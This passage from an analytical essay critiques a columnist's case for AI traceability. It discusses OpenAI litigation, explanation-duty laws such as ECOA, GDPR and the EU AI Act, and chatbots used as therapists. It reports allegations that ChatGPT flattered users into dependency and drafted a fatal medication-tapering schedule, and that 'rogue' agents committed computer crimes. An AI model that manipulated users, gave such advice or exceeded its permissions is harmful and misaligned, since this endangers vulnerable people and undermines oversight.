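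In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the *New York Times* case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Rudden cites the order but leaves out that it has largely ended. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the general duty as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI must still keep most of the logs it had already set aside, though not those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also keep new logs from accounts linked to a list of websites.

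In January 2026, a district judge did uphold the order to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' work, but the judge accepted that even unrelated ones could bear on OpenAI's fair use defense, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. By early November, both sides were waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could settle some or all of the case without a trial.

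These orders required OpenAI to keep and share evidence of what ChatGPT had told people, but not to explain why ChatGPT had said it. A company running an ordinary chatbot with a good log could comply just as well as one using Bast AI's engine.

More wrongful-death suits have been filed against the major chatbot companies since Rudden counted "at least ten." In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege defective design, failure to warn and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of the chat history shows it did not cause his death. OpenAI's defense relies on existing chat records, and the dispute is over what the product did to a vulnerable teenager and whether the company should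 have prevented it.

The Connecticut deaths have led to two lawsuits, one over Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother, Suzanne Adams, and one over his suicide. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won’t be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the suit over his suicide proceed alongside the suit over the killing, which is in state court. Character.AI's settlement with Sewell Setzer's family, which Rudden also mentions, leaves the legal questions open.

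In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded safety claims. The same month, a legal advocacy group that had already helped bring a dozen private suits filed four more. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the group's cases are now part of one coordinated California proceeding.

One recent suit fits Rudden's argument better than the ones she chose. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping their daughter alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In that case, it would matter whether the schedule came from a clinical guideline, and a system limited to approved protocols might have declined to write it.

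A full record can also hurt the organization that keeps it. If a hospital's log shows that its assistant displayed an outdated protocol to a nurse, the patient's lawyer could use it as evidence against the hospital. Rudden presents traceability as a defense, but it only works as one when the traced answer was reasonable to give.

### Laws that require reasons

Rudden's prediction has better support in statutes she doesn't mention. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under the act's regulations, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. This duty predates ChatGPT by decades and applies whether a person or a neural network made the decision.

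The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract of ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure had used their data, and that a complex formula didn't count as one. It suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company can do that by testing a model with altered inputs, one of the after-the-fact methods Rudden regards as inadequate.

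Newer laws go further but are less settled. The EU's AI Act includes a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions. This right was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, in some cases until December 2027. Colorado's 2024 AI Act comes closest to what Rudden has in mind. Its original version requires a company that uses AI to refuse someone a job, a loan or housing to give the principal reasons and identify the kind of data used and its source. Lawmakers moved the start date from February to June 2026 and then considered proposals to replace the act, so the original wording is a poor basis for planning.

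So some deployers have to explain individual decisions. Her bank is the clearest example, if its assistant helps decide who gets a loan. Her university's advising assistant mostly gives information, and these laws don't generally require a reason for every answer a chatbot gives. Where the laws apply, the applicant needs a reason such as "your debts are too high for your income", and a link to the lending policy isn't enough.

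### Chatbots as therapists

In Enterprise AI World's *The Users We Didn't Plan For*, Rudden writes sympathetically about people who use ChatGPT as their therapist. Therapy is expensive, waiting lists run to months, and some people are describing their troubles for the first time. She thinks that putting them into words can help. But she worries about "identity coupling", a term from Helen Edwards of the Artificiality Institute, in which a person stops treating the AI as a tool and experiences it as a relationship. The state attorneys general make a related allegation that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human emotion to build dependency.

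Her remedy is mostly for clinicians. She wants doctors to be able to explain a suggested treatment in court, and patients to see why their doctor recommends one kind of therapy over another. This would be useful in a clinic, but someone typing to a chatbot at 2 a.m. has no clinician. Citing a therapy manual wouldn't make the chatbot feel less like a friend, and might make its advice more persuasive. Limits on flattery and tests of long conversations address users' attachment to the chatbot more directly.

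Her call for complete audit trails is also in tension with these users' privacy. The *New York Times* orders show that a court can require a company to hand over millions of private conversations, even if it removes the names first. Rudden's column doesn't address how a mental health service should decide which records protect its patients and which expose them.

### Highly capable AI

More broadly, Rudden worries about power, cost and scale. In Enterprise AI World's *Why Data Products Break the Binary*, she quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who calls the companies controlling AI "largely unaccountable" and accuses them of "promising God and delivering email prompts". That remark dates from June 2024, when models were far weaker. Rudden also cites rising electricity prices near data centers and the linguist Emily Bender's warning that developers' datasets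 are too large for them to grasp.

In these columns, Rudden doesn't discuss whether people could lose control of highly capable AI, or whether such systems might help someone build a weapon. Her proposals would help with a small part of either problem. Detailed logs would let investigators reconstruct what an AI agent did, which matters now that the states' lawsuits include complaints about "rogue" agents committing computer crimes. But knowing where an agent got its information doesn't reveal what it will do next, and a chemistry assistant built on reliable sources could still give a dangerous answer, even with accurate citations.

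A system that only retrieves approved passages carries much less of this risk because it can do so little. That limit suits a medic following a protocol, but it rules out most of the open-ended work that companies buy highly capable models to do.
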